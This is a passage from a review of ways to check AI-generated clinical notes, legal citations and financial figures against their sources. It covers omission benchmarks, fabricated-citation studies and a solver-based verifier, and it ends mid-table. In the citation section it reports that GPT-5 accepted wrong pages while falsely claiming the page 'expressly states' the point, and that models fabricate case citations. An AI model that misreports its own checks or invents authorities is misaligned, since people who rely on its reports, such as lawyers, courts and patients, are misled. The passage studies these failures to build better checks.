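The counting method probably explains part of these shares. Anderson's and Kernberg's groups graded notes against lists of facts that each note should contain, which allows more opportunities to find omissions than inventions. Omissions also don't always outnumber other errors. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, a scribe that processed video of medication histories made 36 wrong entries and 10 omissions in 2,160 data points. One of the wrong entries recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies.

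Still, the omissions are often serious. Nine of the 13 errors that Anderson and colleagues thought could cause severe harm or death involved omissions. Two of the five scribes left out a pregnant patient's aspirin allergy. Biro and colleagues suggest that clinicians may find omissions the hardest errors to spot, because they have to remember what the patient said, whereas a wrong statement is on the page.

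### Why language models miss gaps

Language models have trouble finding missing text even when the task is simple. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked for the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A short program that compares two files would solve the task, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged only 71.2% on F1, a score that combines the share of missing lines the model found with the share of lines it reported that were actually missing. When Fu and colleagues inserted unrelated lines into the poems instead of removing lines, all three models they tested scored nearly 99.5%.

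Their explanation is that a model's attention mechanism relates pieces of text to one another, and a deleted line leaves no piece to relate to. Putting a visible marker at each gap raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 66.9% to 83.3%. This supports the explanation, although the marker also shows the model where to look. Markers aren't a usable fix for clinical notes, because whoever places them must already know what is missing.

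### A test with known omissions

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) tests whether LLM judges can find omissions in clinical notes. The researchers work at Composo, which sells evaluation tools, and have released their data and prompts.

Clinicians' notes are a natural choice of correct answer for such a test, but they can contain errors and omissions themselves. Fox and colleagues first audited 98 clinicians' notes from two public collections of simulated consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, against their transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, meaning one that could change a patient's care or a reader's understanding of it. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench. Missing facts were the most common kind, but some notes also recorded a doctor's guess as a definite diagnosis.

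The 100% figure depends on one model applying a strict standard, and PriMock57's notes are brief by design. Even so, a scribe compared with such a note could score lower for correctly recording a fact the clinician left out.

Fox and colleagues built their answer key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript, other models audited the list, and the group used it to repair the clinician's note. They then made flawed copies, each with one known error. This produced 500 pairs of a repaired note and a flawed copy. The flawed copy was missing a fact in 298 pairs and had something added or altered in the other 202. People had already listed the facts in 30 consultations that the group wrote itself. The model's lists for 27 of these passed the audit, and they included 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed.

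The eight judge designs cover every combination of three choices: whether the judge checks only that the note is supported or also that it is complete, whether it gives a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it runs once or eight times. All eight used the same GPT-family model with no reasoning before the answer, which Fox and colleagues chose to match the time and cost limits of everyday use.

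The main measure is paired discrimination. If the judge scores the flawed note below its clean twin in $W$ of $N$ pairs and gives both the same score in $T$ pairs, then

$$D=\frac{W+\tfrac12 T}{N}.$$

A judge that guesses or gives every note the same score gets a $D$ of about 0.5. One design scored the incomplete note lower in 27% of omission pairs, tied in 63%, and scored it higher in the remaining 10%. Ties count as half, so $D = 0.27 + 0.315 = 0.585$.

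The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. Even these figures overstate how useful a judge is in practice, because a hospital has only one note and no clean version to compare it with. When false alarms were limited to 10% of clean notes, the best 0-to-10 design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

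Asking the judge more firmly to look for omissions didn't help much. The yes-or-no designs that also checked completeness flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions, but also about 32% of clean notes. Running a judge eight times or asking for a score helped slightly. Giving the judge time to reason helped more, raising one judge's result on omissions from 0.570 to 0.670 on a smaller set of pairs. But it also improved the results on added and altered content, so the gap between those and omissions didn't close.

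The result for single notes depends on the model. When the group reran two of the designs on a Gemini-family model, the gap between additions and omissions remained. However, one design flagged about 20% of notes with omissions and fewer than 4% of clean ones. The model's endpoint doesn't allow reasoning to be switched off, so the improvement may come from the reasoning, the model, or both.

### Checking from a list of facts

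What worked better was replacing "is anything missing?" with many small questions about facts that the transcript does contain. The more elaborate version is a pipeline with four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without access to the note. This gives about 39 facts per consultation.
2. A second step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
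3. For each fact, a model decides whether the note contains it fully, partly or not at all. The system looks again for any fact it judged absent.
4. The system flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

In the last step, the rule about critical facts works better than averaging the verdicts into a coverage score, because one missing fact out of 38 hardly changes an average. On a subset of 47 consultations, a coverage threshold caught 7.6% of notes with omissions while wrongly flagging 2.1% of clean notes. The rule caught 20.6% from the same verdicts, at the same false-alarm rate.

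The other version is a single prompt produced by GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt tells the model to list the transcript's facts and then check the note for each one, the same procedure as before, which GEPA arrived at by itself. Without reasoning, the model flagged clean notes almost as often as incomplete ones, so the system uses reasoning and flags a note if at least two of three runs score it below 10 out of 10.

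| Method | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 0-to-10 judge of the eight | 8.3% | 6.5% | A score |
| Fact-list pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | The missing fact and its severity |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% | A score below 10 |

The single prompt finds more omissions and costs about 5 cents per run, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But when it flags a note, the doctor has to check the note against the transcript again, whereas the pipeline identifies the fact to look for.

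Neither method justifies much confidence that a note it passes has no omissions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 notes have an omission and the rates in the table hold. The pipeline flags about 93 notes, of which 74 have an omission, so flagged notes are well worth checking. But 226 of the 907 notes it passes also have one. A pass from the pipeline lowers the chance of an omission only from 30% to 25%, and a pass from the single prompt lowers it to 22%.

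The rates also changed on real notes. Fox and colleagues ran both methods on 261 notes by commercial scribes from their companion audit, *One note in three* (2026). The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the audit missed, since nobody had repaired the notes to make them complete. A hospital would still have to set thresholds using its own notes.

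To catch both omissions and added or altered content, a hospital needs to check a note's claims as well as compare the note with a fact list. An invented symptom doesn't remove any fact from the note, so it doesn't lower the pipeline's coverage score, which reached only 0.661 on added or altered content, well below the ordinary judges' scores.

### One missing allergy

One of the flawed notes omits the patient's allergy to clindamycin, an antibiotic. An ordinary judge checks whether the transcript supports each statement in the note. The statements are all supported and none mentions clindamycin, so the judge passes the note.

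The pipeline adds the patient's allergy from the transcript to its fact list and grades it critical. It finds no match in the note, so it flags the note and names the missing allergy. A physician who didn't know which system had given which verdict agreed with the pipeline on this note and on nine others where the two systems' verdicts differed. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the physician is one of the paper's authors.

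If the scribe leaves the allergy section blank but writes "avoid clindamycin (allergy)" in the plan, the pipeline finds the fact there and doesn't flag the omission. In 57 notes, Fox and colleagues had removed the main statement of a fact but a full restatement remained elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes, and the single prompt flagged only four. Such repetition is common, with 32% of the facts in the repaired notes appearing in more than one place.

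Reporting no omission is arguably correct here, because the note does contain the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs that the group built, the remaining mention was under a different heading. A doctor who looks only at a blank allergy section before prescribing would miss an allergy mentioned elsewhere. The location may hardly matter for a detail of the patient's history. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately, but they have not yet tested this.

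The list also can't include what the transcript leaves out. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, interpreters made nine omissions. One scribe carried six of them into its notes, and another carried seven. If an interpreter doesn't mention an allergy, a list based on the interpreter's words won't include it.

### Who decides which facts matter

Fact lists for this purpose go back to Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, who point out that a summary should leave irrelevant facts out. Their system uses GPT-4 to list the facts in a consultation, find those missing from the summary, and weight each by its effect on a simulated list of possible diagnoses. The total is

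$$\sum_{f\,\in\,\text{omitted}}\max(i_f,u_f),$$

where $i_f$ is 1 for a critical fact, 0.5 for an important one and 0.1 for any other. The term $u_f$ protects facts that are the only clue to something. It equals 1 if no other fact points for or against a diagnosis in the same way, 1/2 if there is one other, and so on.

In one example, a summary for a patient with fatigue and dizziness omits her low haemoglobin, which gets a weight of 1, and her trip to Vermont, which gets a weight of 0.1. The trip could be critical if her doctor suspected Lyme disease.

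Three doctors agreed with the system about whether the summary omitted a fact in 80% of cases, and about how important the fact was in 89.3%. The second figure is probably too high, because the doctors saw the system's importance grade before giving their own. Weighting facts by their relevance to the diagnosis also seems unsuitable for allergies. A clindamycin allergy doesn't help explain why a patient is tired, so it could get a weight of 0.1, yet it might be the most dangerous fact to leave out.

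Fox and colleagues grade a fact as critical if its loss could change what the next clinician does or remove a safety net. Without written criteria, two models barely agreed on severity, with a kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With the criteria, two models reached 0.66, but these were different models grading a different set of facts. The results depend heavily on which grades the pipeline flags. If it also flags missing "supporting" facts, it catches 59.0% of notes with omissions but flags 35.7% of clean ones, because good notes often leave such facts out.

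Another approach is to learn from the summaries clinicians have written. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 hospital admissions to train a model that predicts which sentences of a record a clinician would include in the summary. An LLM judge then checks whether a new summary covers each of the 100 highest-ranked sentences. In Gemini 2.5 Pro's summaries of 25 test admissions, the system found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two clinicians confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline that used GPT-5-mini to rate importance.

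Learning a ranking of facts from what clinicians record is cheaper than having a language model grade every sentence, and it reflects real decisions. But if clinicians regularly forget to record something important, the model will learn that it doesn't belong in a summary, and the audit of reference notes suggests that they leave out a lot. A hospital could also always check a short list of facts, such as allergies, however the model ranks them.

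### Briefs and company filings

Fu and colleagues say legal reasoning often depends on noticing what is missing, but none of these tests used legal or financial text. The clearest legal example is adverse authority, a decision that goes against the side filing a brief. The American Bar Association's Model Rules require lawyers to disclose any directly adverse decision they know of from the controlling jurisdiction if the other side hasn't cited it. A checker can approve every case cited in a brief and still miss an omitted decision that defeats the argument.

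Listing the facts in a source and looking for each one in the generated text catches only some omissions. If a brief cites an opinion but leaves out an exception to the court's rule, a checker can list the conditions in the opinion and find the one that is missing from the brief. If the brief leaves out a whole case, the checker may have no document that mentions it, so it must first search the court's decisions for cases on the same point. Later steps can't recover a case that this search misses. The two sides also often dispute whether a case is "directly adverse".

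An annual report is closer to a consultation transcript, since the company's risk disclosures are all in one document. But a report can list dozens of risks, many of them generic, and a checker that looked for all of them without grading them by importance would flag almost any short summary. Fox and colleagues saw this with a crude checker that looked for about 62 ungraded facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of clean notes. Under US securities law, a fact is material if, roughly, a reasonable investor would consider it important. Suppose a summary correctly reports that revenue grew by 20% but omits the filing's warning that the customer behind most of that growth is leaving. Every claim is consistent with the filing, but an investor who relied on the summary would be badly misled.

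## Checking legal citations

A brief can also cite decisions incorrectly. American lawyers argue from earlier cases, and when they cite one, they are claiming that it exists, that it can be found at a given place, and that the court decided a certain way. A model can get some of these right and others wrong, so a checker has to test each one separately.

### Six questions about one citation

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) altered a passage from a real appellate brief to test citation checkers. The altered passage cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia*, 370 F.3d 1223, 1224 (D.C. Cir. 2004), and states that members of the US Parole Commission are "persons" under Section 1983 when they act under the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Section 1983 is a civil rights statute that lets people sue officials.

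The numbers work like an address. The opinion is in volume 370 of the *Federal Reporter*, third series, and starts on page 1223. The passage that supports the point should be on page 1224, a number that lawyers call the pincite. A checker has six questions to answer:

1. Does the case exist? Yes. A database lookup of 370 F.3d 1223 returns an opinion.
2. Does the name match the number? Yes, the opinion at that address is *Fletcher*. In a real Pennsylvania filing, by contrast, the Westlaw number next to the name *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* belonged to *Dolberry v. Jakob*.
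3. Is the quotation exact? This passage quotes nothing from *Fletcher*. If it did, a program with the full text of the opinion could search for the words.
4. Does the cited page support the point? No. Liu and colleagues changed the number to an earlier page of the same opinion. To notice, a reader needs a copy that shows where page 1224 begins.
5. Does the case hold what the brief claims? No. The original brief had the commissioners acting under the D.C. Revitalization Act, and Liu and colleagues replaced it with the Eighth Amendment. Both versions name real law, so only someone who reads the opinion can tell which is right.
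6. Is it still good law? Not entirely. The court vacated its judgment on rehearing later that year, on other grounds. A citator, a service that lists what later decisions did to a case, would show this. Finding out whether the point about the commissioners survived takes a reading of the second opinion.

A database search settles whether the case exists and whether the name matches, and a text search settles most questions about quotations. Checking the page and the holding requires reading the opinion, and checking the case's current status requires both a citator and reading. These checks are ordered by difficulty, not by how much harm an error can do. A wrong page may waste a few minutes of a judge's time, while a misstated holding can decide a motion.

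### Fabricated citations in court filings

Liu and colleagues combined their own search with Damien Charlotin's public tracker and found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 19, 2026, the tracker listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. Judges and opposing lawyers now look for these errors, which probably explains some of the growth. In 933 of the 2,203 matters (42%), someone cited a real authority for a point it doesn't support. Checking that every cited case exists would not have caught those errors.

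Newer models still fabricate citations. Liu and colleagues reconstructed 92 drafting prompts from filings with fabricated citations and gave them to eight versions of ChatGPT's free default model, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. They looked up more than 8,000 case citations in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions, and Westlaw, a subscription service. They counted a citation as fabricated if the case did not exist or if the name and number belonged to different cases.

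About 25% of the citations from GPT-3.5 models were fabricated. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release, in mid-2024, and was back up to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. For a brief with 20 citations, if each were fabricated independently at these rates, the chance of at least one fabrication would be

$$1-(1-0.0123)^{20}\approx 22\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-(1-0.0657)^{20}\approx 74\%.$$

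In practice, errors probably cluster in some drafts, which would lower both figures, but even the better rate is far too high for a lawyer to skip checking the citations.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and less famous ones, so each draft takes longer to verify. But the obscurity of the cases doesn't explain why the rate rose again, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases. The experiment is limited because its prompts come from filings that had already gone wrong, and because OpenAI has since moved on from GPT-5.1 to its GPT-6 models. The rates also cover only the first two of the six questions, so they are a lower bound on bad citations.

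### Planted errors in real briefs

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a benchmark of 1,300 short excerpts, to test checkers on harder errors as well. They took 1,000 of the excerpts from 245 federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 are statements of a case's holding that earlier language models had written for a different study. Liu and colleagues checked these against Westlaw and found that only 42 were right.

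The main system they tested is an agent, meaning a language model that chooses each action after seeing the result of the last one. It can look up a citation on CourtListener, search the web, open an opinion, and search or read its text. It keeps a record of whether each citation, quotation and holding is correct, hallucinated or pending, and can take up to 30 steps per excerpt. For comparison, they also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial agent, with the model Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of errors each system found in the 390 test excerpts.

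| Planted error | GPT-5 | Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Name and number from different cases | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| One or two quoted words changed | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Wrong page | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Holding misstated | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |
| All errors (recall) | 84.4% | 62.8% | 66.9% |
| Flags that were right (precision) | 40.8% | 76.1% | 16.9% |

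(The margin of error that the paper prints for Claude Code on wrong pages, 14 points, looks like a mistake, but the 3.6% itself fits the system's overall recall.)

GPT-5's recall of 84.4% sounds good, but its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, so the two published figures reveal how many of its flags were false alarms:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\quad\Rightarrow\quad P=\frac{F_1R}{2R-F_1}=\frac{0.550\times 0.844}{1.688-0.550}\approx 0.41.$$

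About three in five of GPT-5's flags were wrong. In a batch of excerpts with 100 planted errors, GPT-5 would find 84 and raise about 122 false alarms, while Claude Code would find 63 and raise about 20. A lawyer who plans to read every flagged opinion anyway might prefer GPT-5, but a court clerk who screens many filings would probably stop using it because of the false alarms.

The ratio of real errors to false alarms would be worse in an ordinary brief, because errors are rarer there than in LePhantomCite, where about a quarter of the citations contain one. If errors were ten times rarer and false alarms just as frequent, only about one in 15 GPT-5 flags would identify a real error.

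A few of the apparent false alarms were real mistakes by the lawyers who wrote the briefs. One brief misspelled *Plyler v. Doe* as "Plyer v. Doe", and another cited 216 F.3d 659 for a case at 276 F.3d 659. Liu and colleagues corrected the answer key accordingly. These finds are a reason to run an agent on any brief, whoever drafted it.

The perfect scores for nonexistent cases call for some caution. Liu and colleagues built the fakes from reporter series that don't exist, such as "Cal. Rptr. 4th", and altered only citations that were in CourtListener. A language model can also invent a well-formed Westlaw number for an unpublished decision, and a free database might lack such a decision even if it were real. The benchmark doesn't test whether an agent can recognise that kind of fake.

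Agents are also slow. GPT-5 took an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, and half the excerpts had no more than two citations. It reached the 30-step limit in 29.5% of runs, and running out of steps accounted for 36.7% of the errors it missed. It often wasted steps repeating searches that had already failed. The longest brief in the collection has more than 1,000 citations, and checking them at the same pace would take over 4,000 steps.

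### Cases behind a paywall

Court opinions in the United States are in the public domain, but no single free service has all of them. PACER, the federal courts' own system, charges by the page, and commercial providers can bill up to 100 dollars per query. The nonprofit Free Law Project runs CourtListener, which is free but incomplete. Of the 27,949 distinct citations in the briefs that Liu and colleagues collected, 2,854, or about one in ten, were missing from CourtListener. Most of the missing citations had Westlaw or Lexis numbers.

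Gaps in CourtListener's coverage cause false alarms. The test excerpts contained 132 valid citations that are missing from CourtListener. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently because it treated a failed lookup as proof that the case was fake. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, confirmed 40 through other sources, and rightly left 33 undecided when its searches were inconclusive.

GPT-5 confirmed some missing cases by finding other opinions that cited them. That used to be fairly good evidence, but courts now discuss fabricated citations in their own decisions. Westlaw's editors put a warning at the top of the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's February 2026 transfer order in *In re Snowflake* because it discusses citations that are wrong or don't exist. They removed the links but kept the text. A program that searches opinions for the name of a fake case could find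 it in a genuine court document and conclude that the case is real.

The paywall also partly explains the poor results on wrong pages. Page numbers come from the commercial publishers' printed layout, and free copies often leave them out. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

These limits most affect people who represent themselves, since they rarely have a Westlaw subscription, but some lawyers also give cost as a reason for not checking citations. A solo practitioner in a New York trademark case told the court that he could not verify some citations after giving up a legal database he found too expensive. The judge rejected the excuse and ended the case by ruling against his client, according to Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* (2026).

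In Canada, the nonprofit CanLII publishes judgments from all courts for free, with generally complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal has written that checking whether an AI-cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American judges can't assume that checking is this easy, and Liu and colleagues argue that the United States needs either broader free access to judgments or checkers that run on the commercial databases.

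### The right case and the wrong page

Better access would solve only part of the problem, because models also accept wrong pages when given the text. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, gave each model a paragraph with one citation marked and the text of the cited page, or the full opinion if the citation named no page. The model had to decide whether the text supported the point and explain why. The test material came from a collection of court opinions and a collection of briefs.

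Verma corrupted citations in three ways and tested whether 14 model configurations caught the errors. They caught 93% to 100% when Verma replaced the right case with one from an unrelated document, and 74% to 93% when the replacement came from elsewhere in the same opinion and so dealt with related law. When only the page changed, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs.

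One example involves a case about the Trump Taj Mahal casino. An opinion cites page 364 of that case for a quoted sentence requiring courts to analyse statements in context. Verma changed the page number to 371, a page that describes competition among Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the altered citation, and its explanation quoted a sentence about context that isn't on page 371.

For about two-thirds of the wrong pages that GPT-5 missed, its explanation included a false claim that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something. A lawyer who read only the explanation would wrongly become more confident in the citation. The models seem to count a page as support if it deals with the right subject.

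An ordinary text search would have caught many of these misses, as long as it allowed for brackets, ellipses and page breaks. Most of the corrupted passages contain a quotation, and in 92% of those that GPT-5 accepted, the quoted words appear nowhere on the cited page.

Verma instead tried a stricter instruction, asking the model to look for the quoted words, judge the specific page rather than the case in general, and not claim that a page states something it doesn't. The table gives results for court opinions, with the original instruction first and the stricter one second.

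| Model | Wrong pages flagged | Sound citations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% → 77.5% | 34.9% → 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% → 73.2% | 13.1% → 19.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% → 77.9% | 11.9% → 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% → 67.7% | 11.0% → 13.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% → 51.5% | 4.1% → 5.1% |

With the instruction, every model found more wrong pages but also raised more false alarms. Verma concludes that the instruction makes models more sceptical of all citations, not better at picking out bad ones. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false alarms tripled, but it fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well. Opus caught 15 more wrong pages per hundred and raised only one more false alarm per hundred sound citations, although it still missed almost half of the wrong pages.

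Even a perfect reader might score below 100% on this test, because courts repeat themselves and a "wrong" page sometimes supports the point. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with Verma's intended labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs. Repeated text could account for some of the missed pages, but not for those where the quotation is absent.

### Real cases that hold something else

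A Delaware dispute about legal fees shows how a misdescribed case can survive a correction. Vice Chancellor Lori Will recounts in her July 1 order, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (Will, 2026), that the plaintiffs' lawyers used a generative AI tool to revise a brief and filed it without verifying the citations. The other side pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a corrected brief the next day. When the other side objected again, the plaintiffs' lawyers insisted that the cited authorities were real and supported their arguments.

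One of those authorities was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real Delaware decision from 2002. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act for others, such as company directors) nearly always have financial interests aligned with the businesses they serve. Will found no such principle in *Perconti*, which concerns someone's use of corporate funds for personal benefit.

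*Perconti* passes the first two checks because the case exists and its name matches its number. The correction also made other errors in the brief harder to detect, because the lawyers deleted the quotation marks around false statements of law but kept the statements. A text search could have shown that no court had written the quoted words, but now a checker has to read each opinion and decide whether it supports the paraphrase.

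*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Justice Department investigation of a federal prosecutor whose filing contained fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. The prosecutor blamed the errors on a draft filed by mistake and didn't disclose that an AI platform had produced them.

GPT-5 caught 83.2% of the misstated holdings in LePhantomCite and 52.8% of the wrong pages. But some of the misstated holdings were flatly wrong about the case, and the excerpts were short, so they may have been easier to catch than *Perconti*, which was one citation in a full brief. *Perconti* concerns the financial interests of people who run companies, which is close to the subject of the claim, so a model that accepts citations on matching topics might well have passed it.

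### Asking a second model

A simple safeguard is to accept an answer only when two different models agree on it. Demir tested this in October 2026 with CaseHOLD, a set of multiple-choice questions drawn from US court opinions. Each question contains a passage that cites a case, followed by five possible holdings, one of which is the court's actual holding. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions by replacing the right holding with a similar one from another case.

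When a question had no right holding, six ordinary language models still chose one between 38% and 86% of the time. The best of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave a wrong holding on 18.4% of all the questions that Demir set aside for testing combinations of models.

Demir then accepted Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider gave the same one. Pplx-decider is a small model from Perplexity that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Adding it raised the cost by about 1% and reduced wrong citations to 9.4%, but the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was on the list rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

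Per 1,000 questions, the agreement rule prevents 90 wrong citations and causes 97 needless reviews. It is therefore worth using whenever a wrong citation costs more than about 1.1 times as much as an unnecessary lookup,

$$\frac{12.7-3.0}{18.4-9.4}\approx 1.1,$$

and in a court filing it surely does. The lawyer's workload is larger than 12.7% suggests, though. When no listed holding applies and the system sends the question to a person, Demir counts that as a correct result, not as a review.

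Agreement between two models also doesn't check the citation against its source. In this test, both models receive only the passage that cites the opinion, not the opinion itself. The strongest models could pick the right holding about three times in four from the citation alone, so they learned much of the case law in training, and two models may have learned the same error. In the 9.4% of questions that still ended in a wrong citation, both models had picked the same wrong holding.

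### Lexis and Westlaw in 2024

The companies that own the large legal databases should have the most reliable tools if missing data were the main obstacle. Two of them initially made strong claims. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero" in the company's Westlaw research assistant, and LexisNexis promised answers grounded in its authoritative content.

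*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested these claims in 2024 with more than 200 preregistered legal questions. It counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained false information or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions, less often than GPT-4, which had no legal database. Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%. A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI, gave incomplete answers to more than 60%.

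These rates are not comparable with the 6.57% for GPT-5.1, which is a share of citations, not of whole answers. Magesh and colleagues also designed their questions to expose weaknesses, and some rested on a false premise, so a lawyer's everyday questions might have produced fewer errors. The study covers products from 2024, and their makers have since replaced the underlying models, so its rates don't show how the current versions perform.

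None of the 2026 tests by Liu and colleagues, Verma or Demir covers these products. Magesh and colleagues note that legal AI companies restrict use of their tools far more than other AI developers do, which makes independent testing difficult. There is newer evidence that errors still reach courts, but it doesn't include an error rate. Demir cites an October 2026 order about filings whose author admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

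One error from the Stanford study is still instructive, even if the products have since changed. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. *Casey* exists, its name and number match, and it did adopt that standard, so a checker that answered the first five questions correctly would still pass the citation.

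Recent tests offer the least evidence on whether a case is still good law. LePhantomCite has no category for overruled cases, and CourtListener doesn't record whether a decision is still good law. Verma and Demir both say they did not measure later overruling. Until someone tests this, a lawyer has no error rate for it and still needs to look up each case in a citator and read what the later court did.

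## Checking financial figures and written rules with a solver

A program can check whether two figures in an annual report add up to a third, and it will give the same answer every time. It can also apply written rules. If an insurer covers everyone who has held a policy for a year, a program can work out whether someone with 18 months qualifies. Neither check takes the kind of judgment needed to decide whether a court opinion supports a lawyer's paraphrase, so a solver can replace the LLM judge at the last step. A language model usually still has to connect the words to the right figures and rules, and many of the remaining errors happen in that step.

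### Figures that look right

An answer about a company's accounts can have the wrong sign, as well as the wrong year, line item or scale. The VeriFin paper by Hall and colleagues includes a version of Apple's income statement that lists operating income of $133,050 million for fiscal 2025, nonoperating income of $321 million and income before taxes of $132,729 million. Income before taxes is lower than operating income, so the $321 million must be an expense, but the table has no minus sign. Adding it instead of subtracting it gives $133,371 million. The same row shows $269 million for 2024, when it was income.

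A calculation can also use correct figures from the correct year but apply the wrong formula. Apple's gross margin is its gross profit of 195,201 million divided by its revenue, or 46.9%. Dividing by the cost of goods sold instead gives the markup, which is 88.3%.

A program that has only the printed page must work out periods, units and signs from the layout. Companies that file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also tag their figures in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language), a machine-readable format. Each tagged figure, or "fact", comes with an accounting concept, a reporting period and a unit. The filing also includes a calculation linkbase, which lists the items that make up each subtotal and whether to add or subtract them. Apple's, for example, adds research and development costs to selling, general and administrative costs to get operating expenses. Companies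 choose their own tags, so any tagging mistakes carry over to a checker that relies on them.

### VeriFin step by step

VeriFin, which Hall and colleagues published in August 2026, uses these tags to check a numerical answer in five steps:

1. A search program finds passages in the filing, and a language model drafts an answer from them. VeriFin treats this answer as untrusted, so no later step may take a figure or a formula from it.
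2. A language model reads the question and the passages and proposes a plan, which names the metric, the period, the unit, the items needed and the formula.
3. VeriFin binds each item to an XBRL fact with the right concept, period and unit. It takes the value from the filed fact, even if the model extracted a different number from the text.
4. VeriFin looks for a source for the formula other than the answer. It may use an operation stated in the question, the filing's own calculation list, a registry of standard metrics or a definition in the filing's text.
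5. Z3, a widely used solver, tests whether the filed values, the formula and the answer can all hold together.

If step 3 or 4 fails, VeriFin abstains. Otherwise it gives Z3 the constraint

$$\Phi=\bigwedge_i (x_i=m_i^{*})\ \wedge\ (\hat v=f(x))\ \wedge\ (|\hat v-v_c|\le\tau).$$

The $x_i$ are the items, the $m_i^{*}$ are their filed values, $f$ is the formula, $\hat v$ is its result and $v_c$ is the answer being checked. The tolerance $\tau$ is half a unit in the last place the filing reports. Apple reports to the nearest million, so $\tau$ is 0.5 million.

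For operating expenses, $x_1=34{,}550$, $x_2=27{,}601$ and $\hat v=x_1+x_2=62{,}151$. The three possible outcomes are:

| Question and answer | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Total operating expenses: 62,151 million | The difference is 0, within 0.5 | Verified |
| Total operating expenses: 57,467 million | The difference is 4,684, far above 0.5 | Violated |
| "Core" operating expenses, a term with no definition in the filing or the registry: any figure | No formula to test | Abstain |

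When an answer fails the check, Z3 can also return a set of conflicting constraints. In the second row, these are the two filed values, the sum and the limit on the answer, so an analyst can see that the answer is too low and which figures prove it.

A calculator could do this sum as well as Z3. The difficult work is in steps 3 and 4, and by the end of them VeriFin has already calculated the correct answer and could just print it. A separate check is more useful when the figure is already in a draft report that someone is about to sign.

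The tolerance is strict. Even the correct rounding "62.2 billion" would count as violated, because it is 49 million too high.

### Zero false accepts, with conditions

Hall and colleagues tested VeriFin on answers from six language models to three sets of questions. They built one set, XBRLFiling, with 600 questions based on the annual reports of 28 US companies. They also chose 67 numerical questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, two existing collections of questions about financial documents. VeriFin never accepted an answer known to be wrong with any model or question set.

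Its other results depend heavily on which model wrote the answers, as these counts for XBRLFiling show:

| Answer model | Correct answers VeriFin accepted | Correct answers VeriFin rejected | VeriFin abstentions | Wrong answers VeriFin accepted | Wrong answers an LLM judge accepted |
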